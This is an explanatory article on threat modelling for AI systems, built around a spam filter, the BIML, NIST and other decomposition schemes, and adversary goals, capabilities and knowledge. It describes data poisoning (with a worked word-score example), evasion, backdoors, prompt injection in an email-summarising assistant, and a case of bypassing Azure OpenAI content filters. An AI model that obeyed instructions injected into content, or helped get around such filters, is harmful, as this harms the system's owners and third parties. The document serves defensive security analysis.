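# Dividing AI systems into components for threat analysis: data inputs, training, algorithms and communication channels

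## Threat models and the parts of an AI system

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, ideally before an attack, what in a system needs protection, who might attack it and by what route. Engineers developed it for ordinary software and now also apply it to AI systems. An AI system consists of one or more trained models and the data, software, hardware, people and connections needed to build and run them. This is too much to examine at once, so analysts usually start by dividing the system into components. Each component has its own function, inputs and outputs, and the analyst treats it as a single unit. A division based on what each part does, regardless of who owns it or where it runs, is called a functional decomposition.

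A spam filter is a convenient first example because it is small enough to describe completely and has always had determined adversaries.

### A spam filter from collected mail to retraining

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that sorts email into spam, ham (legitimate mail) and unsure. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe an organisation that runs it on the incoming mail of all its users. The organisation first collects past emails and gives each one a label, spam or ham. These labelled emails are the training data. A program then splits every email into tokens, which are roughly words, and counts how often each word occurs in either pile. From the counts it computes a raw spam score for each word:

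score = (share of spam emails with the word) ÷ (share of spam emails with the word + share of ham emails with the word)

Suppose the collection holds 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham emails, and "invoice" occurs in 20 of the spam and 80 of the ham. Its score is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2, which makes the word mild evidence that an email is legitimate. A word found in only one or two emails is weak evidence, so the program moves its score towards a preset value, and adjusts it less as more emails contain the word.

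This counting and scoring is called training, the process of computing a model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, from data. Here the parameters are the word scores. The model consists of the parameters and the formula that uses them to label an email. The learning algorithm is the procedure that produced the parameters, and it would have produced different ones from different mail.

The organisation then releases the model by installing it on the mail server. When a new email arrives, the software looks up the scores of the words in it that best distinguish spam from ham and combines them into a single number between 0 and 1. With the default settings, it labels the email ham if the number is 0.15 or lower, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise. Using a trained model to produce an output from a new input is called inference, and it does not change the model's parameters.

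Spam and ordinary correspondence both change over time, so the organisation runs the training program again, perhaps weekly, on mail that includes the latest messages. Retraining is any later change to the learned parameters using new data. A large language model goes through the same cycle of collection, training, release, use and retraining, but it has billions of parameters instead of a table of word scores, and its developers usually train it in several rounds, first on a vast body of text and then on narrower material.

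### The terms of a threat model

An asset is whatever the defender wants to protect. *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) limits the term to data and the systems that manage data, which for the spam filter would cover the users' mail, the training collection and the parameters. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also includes less tangible things, such as users' trust in the output. The broader definition suits the spam filter because staff who keep finding customers' letters in the spam folder will stop trusting the filter and switch it off.

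The adversary is the person or group that plans or carries out harm to the system. A spammer is the obvious example. Nelson and colleagues also consider a company that is bidding for a contract and wants to stop its rivals' bids from reaching the buyer.

A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through the system, such as the loss of those rival bids. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *threat* lists more than twenty definitions, most of them variations on that idea. A vulnerability is a weakness that allows a threat to happen. NIST's entry *vulnerability* covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in the information system itself. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes.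 So the organisation's habit of training on whatever mail arrives can be a vulnerability even if the software has no bugs.

The attack surface is the set of places where an adversary can put data in, take data out or change how the system works. NIST's definition is nearly identical. For the filter, the attack surface includes every email address open to the internet, the button staff use to report spam, the administrator's login and the channel that delivers software updates.

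A trust boundary is a line across which data pass from a less trusted party or process to a more trusted one. The clearest example is where mail from the internet enters the organisation's server. A less obvious boundary lies further in, where received mail becomes training data, because text written by strangers then affects how the filter treats everyone's mail. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance for design reviews at Microsoft, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told reviewers to change how they view trust boundaries and to assume that an adversary has already compromised both the training data and their supplier. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, objected on his blog Shostack + Friends that the concept had not changed and that analysts simply had to track all the boundaries. He is right about the definition, but the guidance is still useful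 in practice because a reviewer who thinks of the training collection as an internal file may never draw a boundary around it.

Defenders traditionally group their goals for protecting assets under three headings. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can learn what is in the mail, the training data or the parameters. Integrity means that nobody can alter these without authority or manipulate the filter's decisions. Availability means that staff can get their mail and rely on the filter when they need to. Researchers on attacks against machine learning often say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also uses "privacy", both for secrets about the model and for personal information that leaks through its outputs.

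A threat model combines these pieces by stating what the defender protects, from whom, against which attack paths and under which assumptions. An attack path is an ordered series of actions that leads from the adversary's initial access to the adversary's goal. In a very small threat model for the filter, the asset could be the delivery of bids to the purchasing department, and the adversary a rival bidder who can send email to the organisation but has no login. The attack path is to send mail that will enter the training data, wait for the weekly retraining, and rely on the changed filter to hide the other bids. The assumption is that the organisation trains on all the mail it receives. If it trains only on mail that a trusted employee has selected, this attack becomes impossible, or at least much harder. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno,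 Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as a profile of the attackers, their motives and their capabilities, and treats security goals separately.

### Why the code is not enough

An analyst of conventional software can read the rules that programmers wrote, trace what happens to each kind of input and look for places where the program does something unintended. According to Microsoft, traditional threat modelling developed around software of this sort, with known code paths and stable ways of failing. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that in machine learning, developers do not write the decision rules. An algorithm infers them from data, and developers can change them only indirectly, by changing what the algorithm derives them from.

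Suppose an adversary sends the organisation 100 emails that are plainly spam, each containing the word "invoice", and an employee correctly labels them all as spam. At the next retraining, the word occurs in 120 of 1,100 spam emails and still in 80 of 1,000 ham emails, so its score rises from 0.2 to about 0.58. The word used to count in favour of an email and now counts slightly against it. The adversary has changed the filter's rules by influencing its training data, even though the employee made no mistake and the program worked as intended. An auditor would find nothing to repair in the source code.

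Shifting one word's spam score will rarely determine how an email is classified, but an adversary can shift the scores of many words at once. Nelson and colleagues found that an adversary who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

Barreno and colleagues trace the difficulty to an assumption in many learning methods that training data and the data a model processes in use come from the same source and follow the same statistical pattern. If that holds, a model that makes few errors on the training data should make few on new data. An adversary has good reason to break this assumption, and can do so during training or in use. Poisoning changes the training data or model updates so that the resulting model behaves as the adversary wants, as in the example of the invoices. Evasion changes an input at inference so that the model gives the wrong output. For example,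 a spammer can disguise the words that would give an email away, without changing the model.

Randomness only partly explains how AI differs from other software, though commentators often attribute the difference to it. It does matter in generative systems, and Microsoft lists nondeterminism first among the traits that make them hard to analyse. But a spam filter that gives the same email the same score every time until it is retrained is still open to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that the learning algorithms in wide use also lack security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can give for some of their methods, so most defences rest on the observation that they seem to work.

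### Attacks on learning and conventional intrusions

Poisoning and evasion are attacks on learning, which exploit the fact that a model's rules come from statistical patterns in data. A conventional intrusion targets the computers around the model by the same means as an intrusion into a payroll system, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks on learning and leave the rest to the existing cybersecurity literature. That limit is reasonable for a taxonomy, but an analyst defending a particular system has to consider both kinds of attack, because an adversary will take whichever route is easier.

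An attacker can often get the same result by corrupting the training data or by tampering with the trained system directly. The rival bidder could make the bids disappear by poisoning the filter with weeks of carefully composed spam, or by breaking into the mail server and overwriting the file of word scores in a minute. An organisation that inspects its training data but neglects its passwords is still exposed to the faster attack.

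Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that conventional flaws serve as entry points for attacks on the AI, and that weaknesses in the AI increase the damage from conventional breaches. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains its models on oil-futures prices collected from a trusted website. Intruders break into the website through an ordinary flaw in its database software and alter the figures. The company then trains its next model on poisoned data, although its own computers were never breached. An attack on the AI can also lead to a conventional one. If an adversary has learned to evade a spam filter, the filter will deliver an email with a malicious attachment, and an employee who opens it may give the adversary a foothold on the internal network.

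Most organisations divide the work between security engineers and data scientists, who seldom have each other's skills, as Marshall and colleagues observe. An attack path that runs from one group's components to the other's is therefore harder to see, because there may be nobody who examines all of it.

### The system as a data flow diagram

Such paths become easier to find once the analyst has drawn the system, usually as a data flow diagram. According to Shostack + Friends, these diagrams date from the 1970s and only later acquired trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines a process as a task that receives, changes or redirects data; a data store as a place where data is kept, permanently or temporarily; an external entity as a person or system outside the defender's direct control; and a data flow as the movement of data between any of these.

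In the spam filter, the outside parties are the senders, the staff who read and report mail, and the project that maintains the software. Staff count as outside parties because the organisation cannot fully control what they click. The three processes are scoring, which applies the model to new mail; collection, which copies mail and its labels for later training; and training. The stores are the mailboxes, the training archive and the model file. The two most important trust boundaries are an outer one around the organisation's machines and an inner one around everything that can change the filter's rules: collection, the archive, training and the model file.

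| Data | From | To | Passes into a more trusted zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New email | Senders | Scoring | Yes, from the internet into the organisation |
| Email with its label | Scoring | Mailboxes | No |
| Copies of received email | Mailboxes | Collection | Yes, from daily mail into training material |
| Reports of spam | Staff | Collection | Yes, from one user to a filter that all users share |
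| Labelled email | Collection | Training archive | No |
| Labelled email | Training archive | Training | No |
| New word scores | Training | Model file | No |
| Word scores and thresholds | Model file | Scoring | No |
| Software updates | Software project | Scoring and training | Yes, from an outside supplier into the organisation |

An outsider's email crosses two boundaries, first when the filter classifies it and later when it becomes training data that affects how the filter classifies other mail. A check at the outer boundary, such as a virus scan, doesn't protect the second one, because a virus-free email can still shift the filter's word scores.

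The parts of the diagram fall into four functions. Data inputs are what the system receives and processes during use, in this case the new emails to be scored. Training and retraining include the collection of mail, the archive, and the program that turns the archive into parameters. Algorithm and model cover the formulas for learning and scoring, along with the parameters and thresholds. Communication covers the connections that carry mail, reports, model files and updates. The security of a connection is a separate concern from the safety of its contents. An insecure link can expose a harmless email to tampering, but securing the link does not stop it from delivering a poisoned one.

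This is one useful division among several. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by life-cycle stage, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues base their analysis on eight types of asset. A division by function is practical because it still applies when ownership of the parts changes. For example, an organisation that rents its spam filter from a cloud provider still depends on a training process, and its analyst still has to ask whose mail is used for training.

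## Ways of dividing an AI system into components

To make a functional decomposition of the spam filter, an analyst follows an email and the numbers derived from it through the system and treats each job as a component: splitting the text into words, scoring the email, copying it for later training, and counting words. Each job counts as one component, even if it shares a program with another job or runs on twenty servers.

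Security researchers also divide AI systems by life-cycle stage, by asset and by software layer. Several of the best-known schemes combine these approaches.

### Function, life-cycle stage, asset and layer

Division by life-cycle stage follows the order of events. The spam filter's stages would be collection, training, release, use and retraining. This suits a project manager who needs to know which checks come before release. It works less well for the code that splits emails into words, because that code runs during training and again for every new email. A stage-by-stage review covers the code twice, or not at all if the reviewer of each stage leaves it to the other. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes a related problem in the AI Quality Management Guideline, which is organized by process and so spreads the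 description of a single attack over many subsections.

Dividing a system by asset helps an organisation decide where to focus first, because every item on the list is something it wants to protect. However, this method makes it easy to miss processes. For example, the filter's training program is open source, so nobody needs to steal it, but an adversary who alters the organisation's copy can change every word score.

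Division by software layer separates the hardware, the operating system, the machine-learning library and the application. It suits the people who install security updates, because a flaw in the operating system belongs to one layer and usually to one team. But every job in an AI system uses several layers at once. In *AI Enabling Technologies*, a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) describe training a model to label three-second video clips. They prepared the data on ordinary processors and trained the model on graphics processors, using the open-source packages TensorFlow and Keras. A list of those layers would not show whether the training videos had been poisoned.

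The functional approach can also miss risks, because components with different jobs may share a server or an administrator's account. An intruder who takes over that server or account reaches all of them. An analyst should therefore check a functional diagram against a list of machines and accounts.

### From sensor to action

The simplest functional scheme follows data through a system in use. Earlier threat models had concentrated on the learning algorithm. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) wanted to cover the rest of the system too, and their survey of attacks and defences, *SoK*, distinguishes four steps. The system collects inputs from sensors or stored data, software processes them into a form the model can use, the model produces an output, and a person or another system acts on it. In a self-driving car, a camera records the road, software turns the image into pixel values,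 the model recognises a stop sign, and the car brakes. A network intrusion detector records network events, groups them into flows, labels one flow as an attack, and blocks further traffic from its source address.

Dividing the system this way shows that it can be attacked before any data reach a computer and after the model has finished. An attacker can alter the stop sign, or intercept the model's correct answer and replace it before it reaches the brakes. Testing the model on ordinary road images would reveal neither problem.

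Papernot and colleagues treat training separately from the four steps, with the collection and checking of training data as a further attack surface. They also distinguish the attack surface from what a particular adversary knows. An insider with access to the intrusion detector's model and an eavesdropper who sees only network traffic face the same surface, but the insider is much better able to exploit it.

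Gadepally and colleagues wrote for the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, where a person usually considers a model's output before a decision is made. Their architecture runs from sensors and other data sources through data conditioning and algorithms to human–machine teaming, the step in which people turn a model's results into something they can act on. Including that step lets an analyst consider what happens when a tired operator accepts a wrong answer. Data conditioning, which includes cleaning, combining and labelling data, is also a separate component. By some accounts it takes up nearly 80% of the time spent developing an AI application, which suggests that many people and scripts handle the data at this stage.

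The architecture also includes computing and "robust AI", which support all the steps. Computing is a layer that every step runs on. Robust AI is a collection of aims and activities, including explainability, testing, security and policy. It has no inputs or outputs of its own, so it is not a component in a functional decomposition.

The survey adds three dimensions for security analysis. Access is what the adversary knows about the system or can reach. Agenda is what the adversary wants, from lowering an algorithm's confidence to taking control of the whole system. Attack pipeline is where the attack happens, such as at a sensor or in the model's parameters. Only the attack pipeline divides the system into parts, and Gadepally and colleagues caution that it is not independent of the other two. An adversary who wants to lower a model's confidence may need only some samples or training data,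 but taking control of the system may require access to many components or detailed knowledge of the design.

### The nine components of the BIML analysis

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small research group led by Gary McGraw, a software security specialist. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) look for weaknesses in a system's design rather than errors in individual lines of code. They analyse a generic machine learning system with nine components and expect its risks to turn up in almost any specific system. Four of the components are processes: dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation and the inference algorithm. The other five are things or collections of things.

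As an example, the analysis maps the nine components onto Google's Neural Machine Translation system, which the public used through Google Translate. The right-hand column of the table shows how many risk labels the analysis attaches to each component.

| Component | In Google's translation system | Risk labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Google's internal datasets; Google mentions Wikipedia articles and news sites | 13 |
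| 2. Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into smaller pieces | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | A network that encodes the source sentence, an attention module, and a network that produces the translation | 11 |
| 5. Evaluation | Training in two rounds until the system gets consistent scores for translation quality on the test set | 7 |
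| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| 7. Model | Settings chosen by developers and millions of learned parameters | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The Google Translate interface | 5 |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |

McGraw and colleagues call this kind of mapping straightforward, but two entries look misplaced. The networks listed under "learning algorithm" are the model's structure. The training procedure, which adjusts the parameters first by fitting them to example translations and then by reinforcement learning, appears under "evaluation". An analyst checking who could tamper with the training procedure would look under "learning algorithm" and not find it. Anyone who borrows the nine names should define them before using them.

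Separating raw data, dataset assembly and datasets works better, because different people have access to each. Anybody can edit a Wikipedia article. Someone tampering with the sentence pairs needs access to the assembly process, perhaps as a contractor, and someone changing the finished training set needs an account on the company's machines. An adversary can poison the data at any of these three points, and McGraw and colleagues note that an adversary might coordinate changes at several of them.

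Evaluation should also be its own component, although many simpler diagrams omit it. If a model learns six categories and its developers test it on only two, good results are little evidence of how it handles the other four. An adversary who can influence how the data are divided between training and testing could exploit such a gap. Generative models also have settings that developers can adjust at inference, such as how much randomness to allow in the output. Someone who quietly changes these settings after evaluation can put the system in a state that nobody has tested.

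### Three surfaces and six classes of attack

McGraw and colleagues identify three attack surfaces, which are deployment, engineering and data sources. Deployment covers the model and inference software in use, along with supporting hardware and web servers. It is the easiest to attack because an adversary can often study a public interface or a purchased device for as long as necessary. Engineering, where developers assemble data and build the model, is further from the system's daily behaviour but fully determines it. Sensitive data may be most exposed there. Data sources are even more remote, but they may be particularly easy to manipulate unnoticed.

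The same analysis sorts known attacks into six classes, based on whether the adversary manipulates or extracts its target and whether that target is the training data, an input or the model.

| | Training data | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulate** | Change the data from which the model learns | Compose an input that gets a wrong output | Publish a model with hidden behaviour for others to adopt |
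| **Extract** | Recover details of the training data by querying or inspecting the model | Recover a secret input from a public output | Copy the model's behaviour or parameters |

Input extraction matters when outputs are public and inputs are private. For example, an adversary who sees the dose of a drug that a model has recommended might infer facts in the patient's medical record. An adversary may extract a model simply to steal it, or to prepare another attack, since they can examine the copy freely and look for inputs that fool the original.

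The grid is easy to remember, and each class suggests a specific question to ask about a system. But its rows cover only manipulation, which attacks integrity, and extraction, which attacks confidentiality, so it has no row for attacks on availability. It also has no column for outputs, even though McGraw and colleagues call an attack on the output the second most obvious direct attack on a machine learning system. For example, someone who alters a translation on its way from Google to the reader hasn't manipulated the training data, the input or the model.

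### Seventy-eight risks

The full analysis lists 78 risks. Counted by label, 68 belong to the nine components and 10, such as the risk that errors spread from one part to another, belong to the system as a whole. The label "inference:3" appears twice, once for settings at inference and once for confidence scores, so there are 79 separate risks. The number of risks listed for a component does not measure how dangerous it is. The learning algorithm has more labels than any component except raw data, but McGraw and colleagues judge that it presents far less of a security risk than the data do.

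Adam Shostack, reviewing the work in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called it an important step but had reservations about its list of risks. He found some of the risks hard to tell apart. For instance, "data confidentiality" and "storage" are separate risks to raw data, although he would have expected insecure storage to be one way of losing confidentiality. The list also mixes things an adversary might do, things that might go wrong, and consequences such as legal trouble. He counted the ten system-wide risks separately from the 78, but the labels add up to 78 only if those ten are included.

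Shostack's most useful criticism is that McGraw and colleagues attach risks to processes and things but not to the data flows between them. He thought that covering the flows as well would have reduced the overlap between risks but added repetition. He concluded that the work is "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". STRIDE, a widely used list of six types of threat, prompts engineers to find problems in their own design, while the BIML list is more like a library where they can look problems up. He regarded these difficulties as usability problems that could be tested with the intended readers, and did not consider them fatal.

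In January 2024 the institute published a second analysis, which lists 81 risks of large language models. BIML presents it partly as a demonstration that the original list can be adapted to a more specific technology. In the abstract of a conference talk, McGraw attributes 23 of the 81 risks (about 28%) to the "black box" of the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which other companies build their products. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024) similarly states that lack of visibility is the root cause of more than a quarter of the risks.

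A company that rents a language model can inspect its own inputs and outputs. The raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation and model are all with the provider. An adversary can still attack these components, but the company's analyst can only record assumptions about them. McGraw told Rik Farrow, who interviewed him about the report, that regulators should require the builders of foundation models to disclose what went into the models and how they were fine-tuned, much as food manufacturers list ingredients.

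### Assets, and two environments

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also start from the problem that defenders can see little of the infrastructure behind the models they use. Their eight asset types are:

- inputs;
- outputs;
- output details or explanations, such as confidence scores;
- datasets;
- model parameters;
- validation or monitoring criteria;
- validation or monitoring results;
- hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose, such as the size of a network or the speed at which it learns.

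Some of these fine distinctions are useful. Output details are separate from outputs because many attacks need a confidence score as well as the answer. Validation results are an asset because a report on where a model fails would show an adversary where to attack, and it may be stored in a shared folder that nobody considers sensitive.

The types support what the proposal calls bottom-up analysis. Top-down analysis begins with a known attack, perhaps from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of adversary techniques against AI systems. The analyst checks whether an adversary could perform each step of the attack on the product. The analyst must repeat this for each new attack, and each pass requires knowledge of every environment in which the system's parts were built. Bottom-up analysis begins with the vulnerabilities the organisation has already found and records what each would let an adversary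 do to each type of asset. If the spam filter's archive has a weak password, for example, the analyst notes that an intruder could make arbitrary changes to the training dataset and so influence the model. When the analyst learns of another attack, they only have to check whether any recorded vulnerability gives an adversary what the attack requires.

"Make arbitrary changes" and "influence" belong to a scale of nine capabilities, four for reading an asset, four for changing it and one for its availability. Control over part of an asset usually gives weaker control over the whole. For example, a language model that can use outside tools receives a written description of each tool as part of its input. An adversary who can rewrite one of these descriptions at will can add text to the model's input but cannot read or replace the rest of it. Similarly, complete control of the training data gives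 an adversary influence over the model but not the power to set its parameters one by one.

All eight types are forms of data, so the scheme has no obvious place for the programs that process them. An altered training program would appear only through its effect on the parameters. The datasets type also combines training data with documents that a language model looks up during use, which reach the model by different routes and affect it differently. The examples under validation criteria are, apparently by mistake, a copy of those under inputs. A deeper problem is that an entry in a list of assets captures only one of a model's roles. Brauchler (2024), in the consultancy NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, notes that a model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same threat model. The organisation protects the spam filter and also relies on it for protection.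 A language model that follows a stranger's instructions also acts against its owner.

Kiribuchi and colleagues use a coarser division, into a training environment, where developers train and fine-tune models, and an operation environment. In operation, an application passes inputs from people, sensors or other systems to the model, which may also consult internal or external documents and use other software through plugins. Their diagram includes data that return from operation to training for continuous or periodic fine-tuning, so an analyst can see that an attack on current users may alter a later version of the model. The guide assumes that ordinary defences against intrusion are already in place, so the diagram does not help find conventional attacks on the machines.

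Kiribuchi and colleagues say that their architecture does not fit federated learning, a method in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only the resulting updates. The likely reason is that each phone or laptop belongs to both environments. A functional diagram suits federated learning better because it can show training on the devices and a communication channel that carries the updates.

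### The schemes compared

The following table maps the five schemes to the four functions introduced with the spam filter. Outputs could fit under two of these functions, because the model produces them and a channel delivers them. The table lists them under communication, where an adversary can intercept them.

| Scheme | Data inputs | Training and retraining | Algorithm and model | Communication |
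|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, data pipeline | Collection and processing of inputs | Described beside the pipeline, as offline or online | Model | Delivery of the output to a person or system that acts on it |
| Gadepally and colleagues, architecture | Data sources and data conditioning | No separate part; shares data conditioning and algorithms | Algorithms | No separate part; human–machine teaming covers results given to people |
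| McGraw and colleagues, nine components | Inputs | Raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, evaluation | Learning algorithm, model, inference algorithm | Outputs; other connections appear only as arrows |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, eight asset types | Inputs; documents for lookup | Training and validation datasets, validation criteria and results, training settings | Model parameters, settings for the model's structure | Outputs and output details |
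| Kiribuchi and colleagues, two environments | Inputs and retrieved knowledge in operation | Training environment, including data returned from operation | Trained model within an application | Plugins, links to outside systems, and the return path to training |

The three more recent schemes cover training fully, while the two older ones cover it only thinly. Communication is the weakest column overall. Most schemes draw connections as arrows but analyse only the components the arrows join, the omission Shostack criticised in the BIML work. An analyst who adopts any of these schemes should add the channels and list who can read, alter or interrupt each one.

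### A prompt is both data and instruction

A prompt is the text that a language model receives at inference. Suppose the organisation with the spam filter adds an assistant that summarises incoming mail. Each prompt then contains a standing instruction from the developer (the system prompt), followed by an employee's request and the text of the email. The system prompt has the role that program code has in conventional software, while the email is only data to process. But the model receives them all as a single sequence of text, and may follow an instruction that a stranger has written into the email.

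The whole prompt functions as a data input, since it arrives during use and leaves the parameters unchanged. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also classify system prompts, earlier conversation and tool descriptions as inputs. McGraw, however, told Farrow that the prompts developers write to shape a model's behaviour are a third stage of learning, after training on a vast body of text and fine-tuning on chosen examples, though this stage does not deeply adjust the network.

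Both views have some merit. An email affects one summary, whereas the system prompt affects every summary until somebody changes it, much as a parameter would. For a threat model, the practical solution is to divide the prompt by who can write each part and how long that part stays in use. The system prompt then gets the same protection as the model file, with a record of who changed it and when, and the email counts as untrusted input. This division settles who is responsible for each part but does not keep the parts separate inside the model, so the analyst needs a further control at the trust boundary on the diagram, such as a rule that the assistant cannot send mail by itself.

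### Online learners

An online learner updates its parameters as new data arrive. If the spam filter adjusted its word scores after every email, each email would be both an input and a piece of training data. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that inputs and training data may not be distinct in this setting, and that separating engineering from deployment also becomes less appropriate. They distinguish input manipulation, which changes the system's response to the malicious input itself, from data manipulation, which changes its response to later inputs. A single email could do both, by getting through the filter today and making the filter more likely to accept similar messages tomorrow.

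A functional diagram can represent this with two arrows from the same email, one to scoring and one to training. Schemes based on stages or environments have more trouble, because training and use now happen at the same time and in the same place. It would still be a mistake to merge the two functions, because they need different controls. With weekly retraining, mail waits in an archive where somebody can inspect it before the filter learns from it. An online learner leaves little or no time for inspection, so the organisation has to check each update automatically or, as McGraw and colleagues suggest, periodically return the model to a known state.

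### What makes a good division

A good division covers the whole system. An analyst can test this by following a piece of data from its origin to its last effect and checking that every store, process and connection on the way belongs to a component. The six classes of attack fail this test because they don't cover the output. The four functions pass only if evaluation counts as part of training and delivery of the output counts as part of communication. Hardware and people have no column of their own, so the list of machines and accounts has to cover them.

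Two parts of the system should also be separate components if an adversary can reach one without reaching the other. For example, staff reports of spam and the training archive are both used for retraining, but any employee can file a report and only an administrator can open the archive. Treating two files as separate components when they have the same folder and permissions would usually add work without adding information.

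Each component should be small enough for the analyst to name a specific protection and the person responsible for it. "Training and retraining" is too large. The organisation might limit how many reports one employee can submit, restrict access to the archive and verify the training program before each run, and these measures belong to three smaller components. The four functions therefore work best as headings, with further divisions wherever access or controls differ. But too much detail can make the analysis too long. Shostack contrasted a STRIDE session with the longer, more elaborate project that the BIML list seemed to require, and a small team may never finish such a project.

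## What adversaries want, what they can reach and what they know

A list of components shows where an adversary could act. To judge which attacks are likely, an analyst also has to consider what the adversary wants to happen (their goal), what they can read, change or send (their capability), and what they understand about how the system works (their knowledge).

An adversary's actions rarely reveal the goal, because one action can serve several. If an outsider sends 1,000 odd emails to the organisation with the spam filter, they may be testing which wording gets through, filling the training archive with misleading text, or trying to overload the mail server. The server's log would look much the same in each case. An analyst who assumes the goal is to overload the server may protect it and leave the archive exposed.

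### Goals in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by which property of the system the adversary wants to violate. They distinguish predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. Three adversary objectives apply to both, and each opposes one of the defender's traditional goals. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system, an integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that suit the adversary, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information.

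Generative systems give adversaries a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use, such as a system prompt or training to refuse dangerous requests. Misuse differs from the other three goals because the system may work well for everyone else, and the harm often falls on people who have never used it.

A case in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2026) shows how misuse combines with other harms. A group called Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. It bypassed the content filters and sold access to others, who made abusive images, including intimate images of celebrities. The customers whose credentials were used lost money, and the images could harm the people they depicted.

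The taxonomy's index lists some techniques under several objectives. Prompt injection, which uses malicious instructions to override the developer's, appears under all four. Indirect prompt injection, in which the adversary places instructions in content that a language model will read while working for someone else, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Data poisoning appears under availability and integrity, since an adversary can use it to ruin a model generally or to cause a few chosen errors.

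The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which describes a route rather than a goal. One such route is a malicious model that a developer downloads and builds into a product. Cisco, which employs two of the taxonomy's authors, explains that the taxonomy's diagrams leave these attacks out because they do not violate a specific property of a model. An analyst using the index should record the supply chain as part of the attack path and identify the adversary's goal separately.

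According to Cisco, the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues expanded the treatment of generative systems and added the index. NIST's page still listed it as the current edition in late 2026. In April 2025, NIST uploaded a corrected file with updated author affiliations and better figure descriptions. In June 2025, it acknowledged an error on page x, where the index begins, and deferred the correction to a future revision. An attack's place in the index is therefore worth checking against the chapter that describes the attack.

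### Capabilities

For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. All of them have an equivalent in the spam filter.

| Capability | What it means | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The adversary can insert or change training samples | Sending mail that will enter the archive |
| Model control | The adversary can change the model's parameters or send malicious updates to a shared model | Overwriting the file of word scores |
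| Testing data control | The adversary can change the inputs that the model receives in use | Disguising words in an email |
| Source code control | The adversary can change the algorithm's code or a library it uses | Tampering with the open-source training program |
| Query access | The adversary can submit inputs and see the outputs | Sending test messages to an account behind the filter |
| Label limit | The adversary cannot choose the labels of training samples | Leaving an employee to decide what counts as spam |

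The label limit is a restriction on the other capabilities, and it matters because some poisoning attacks work in spite of it. The adversary who sent 100 obvious spam emails containing the word "invoice" did not need to control any labels, because the attack relied on the employee labeling the emails correctly.

Some attacks need more than one capability. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The adversary usually needs to control training data to plant it and an input to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require both. An analyst who considers the training archive and incoming mail separately could easily miss that the same outsider can reach both.

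The list for generative systems is shorter: control of training data, control of the model, query access and resource control. Resource control is the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads during use, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. Query access varies between services. One may return only text, while another lets users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probability of each word.

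Neither list includes control of a communication channel, such as the ability to change an email's label between the scoring program and the mailbox. The taxonomy leaves this out because it focuses on attacks that exploit learning. An analyst should add channel control as another row.

### Knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues sort adversaries' knowledge into three levels. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the whole machine learning system, including its training data, the model's structure and the settings its developers chose. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about the system and relies on the interfaces open to ordinary users. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For instance, the adversary might know the model's structure but not its parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

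An outsider who attacks SpamBayes has gray-box knowledge. The program is open source, so anyone can read its scoring formula and default thresholds, but the word scores depend on the organisation's own mail.

Few adversaries have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. A defence that works only while its design stays secret may fail after one leak. Black-box attacks are the most practical, though calling a system a black box can make it sound safer than it is. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) points out that an adversary who has built a copy of the model has white-box knowledge of the copy.

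Knowing a model's parameters does not let an adversary change them. According to MITRE, researchers from the security company Skyld recovered several AI models from Google's Photos app for Android. Some of the files were encrypted, but the app had to decrypt them before use, and the researchers captured the decrypted versions. This gave them no control over the copies on other people's phones. A company that ships a model inside an app should still assume that adversaries will have white-box knowledge of it.

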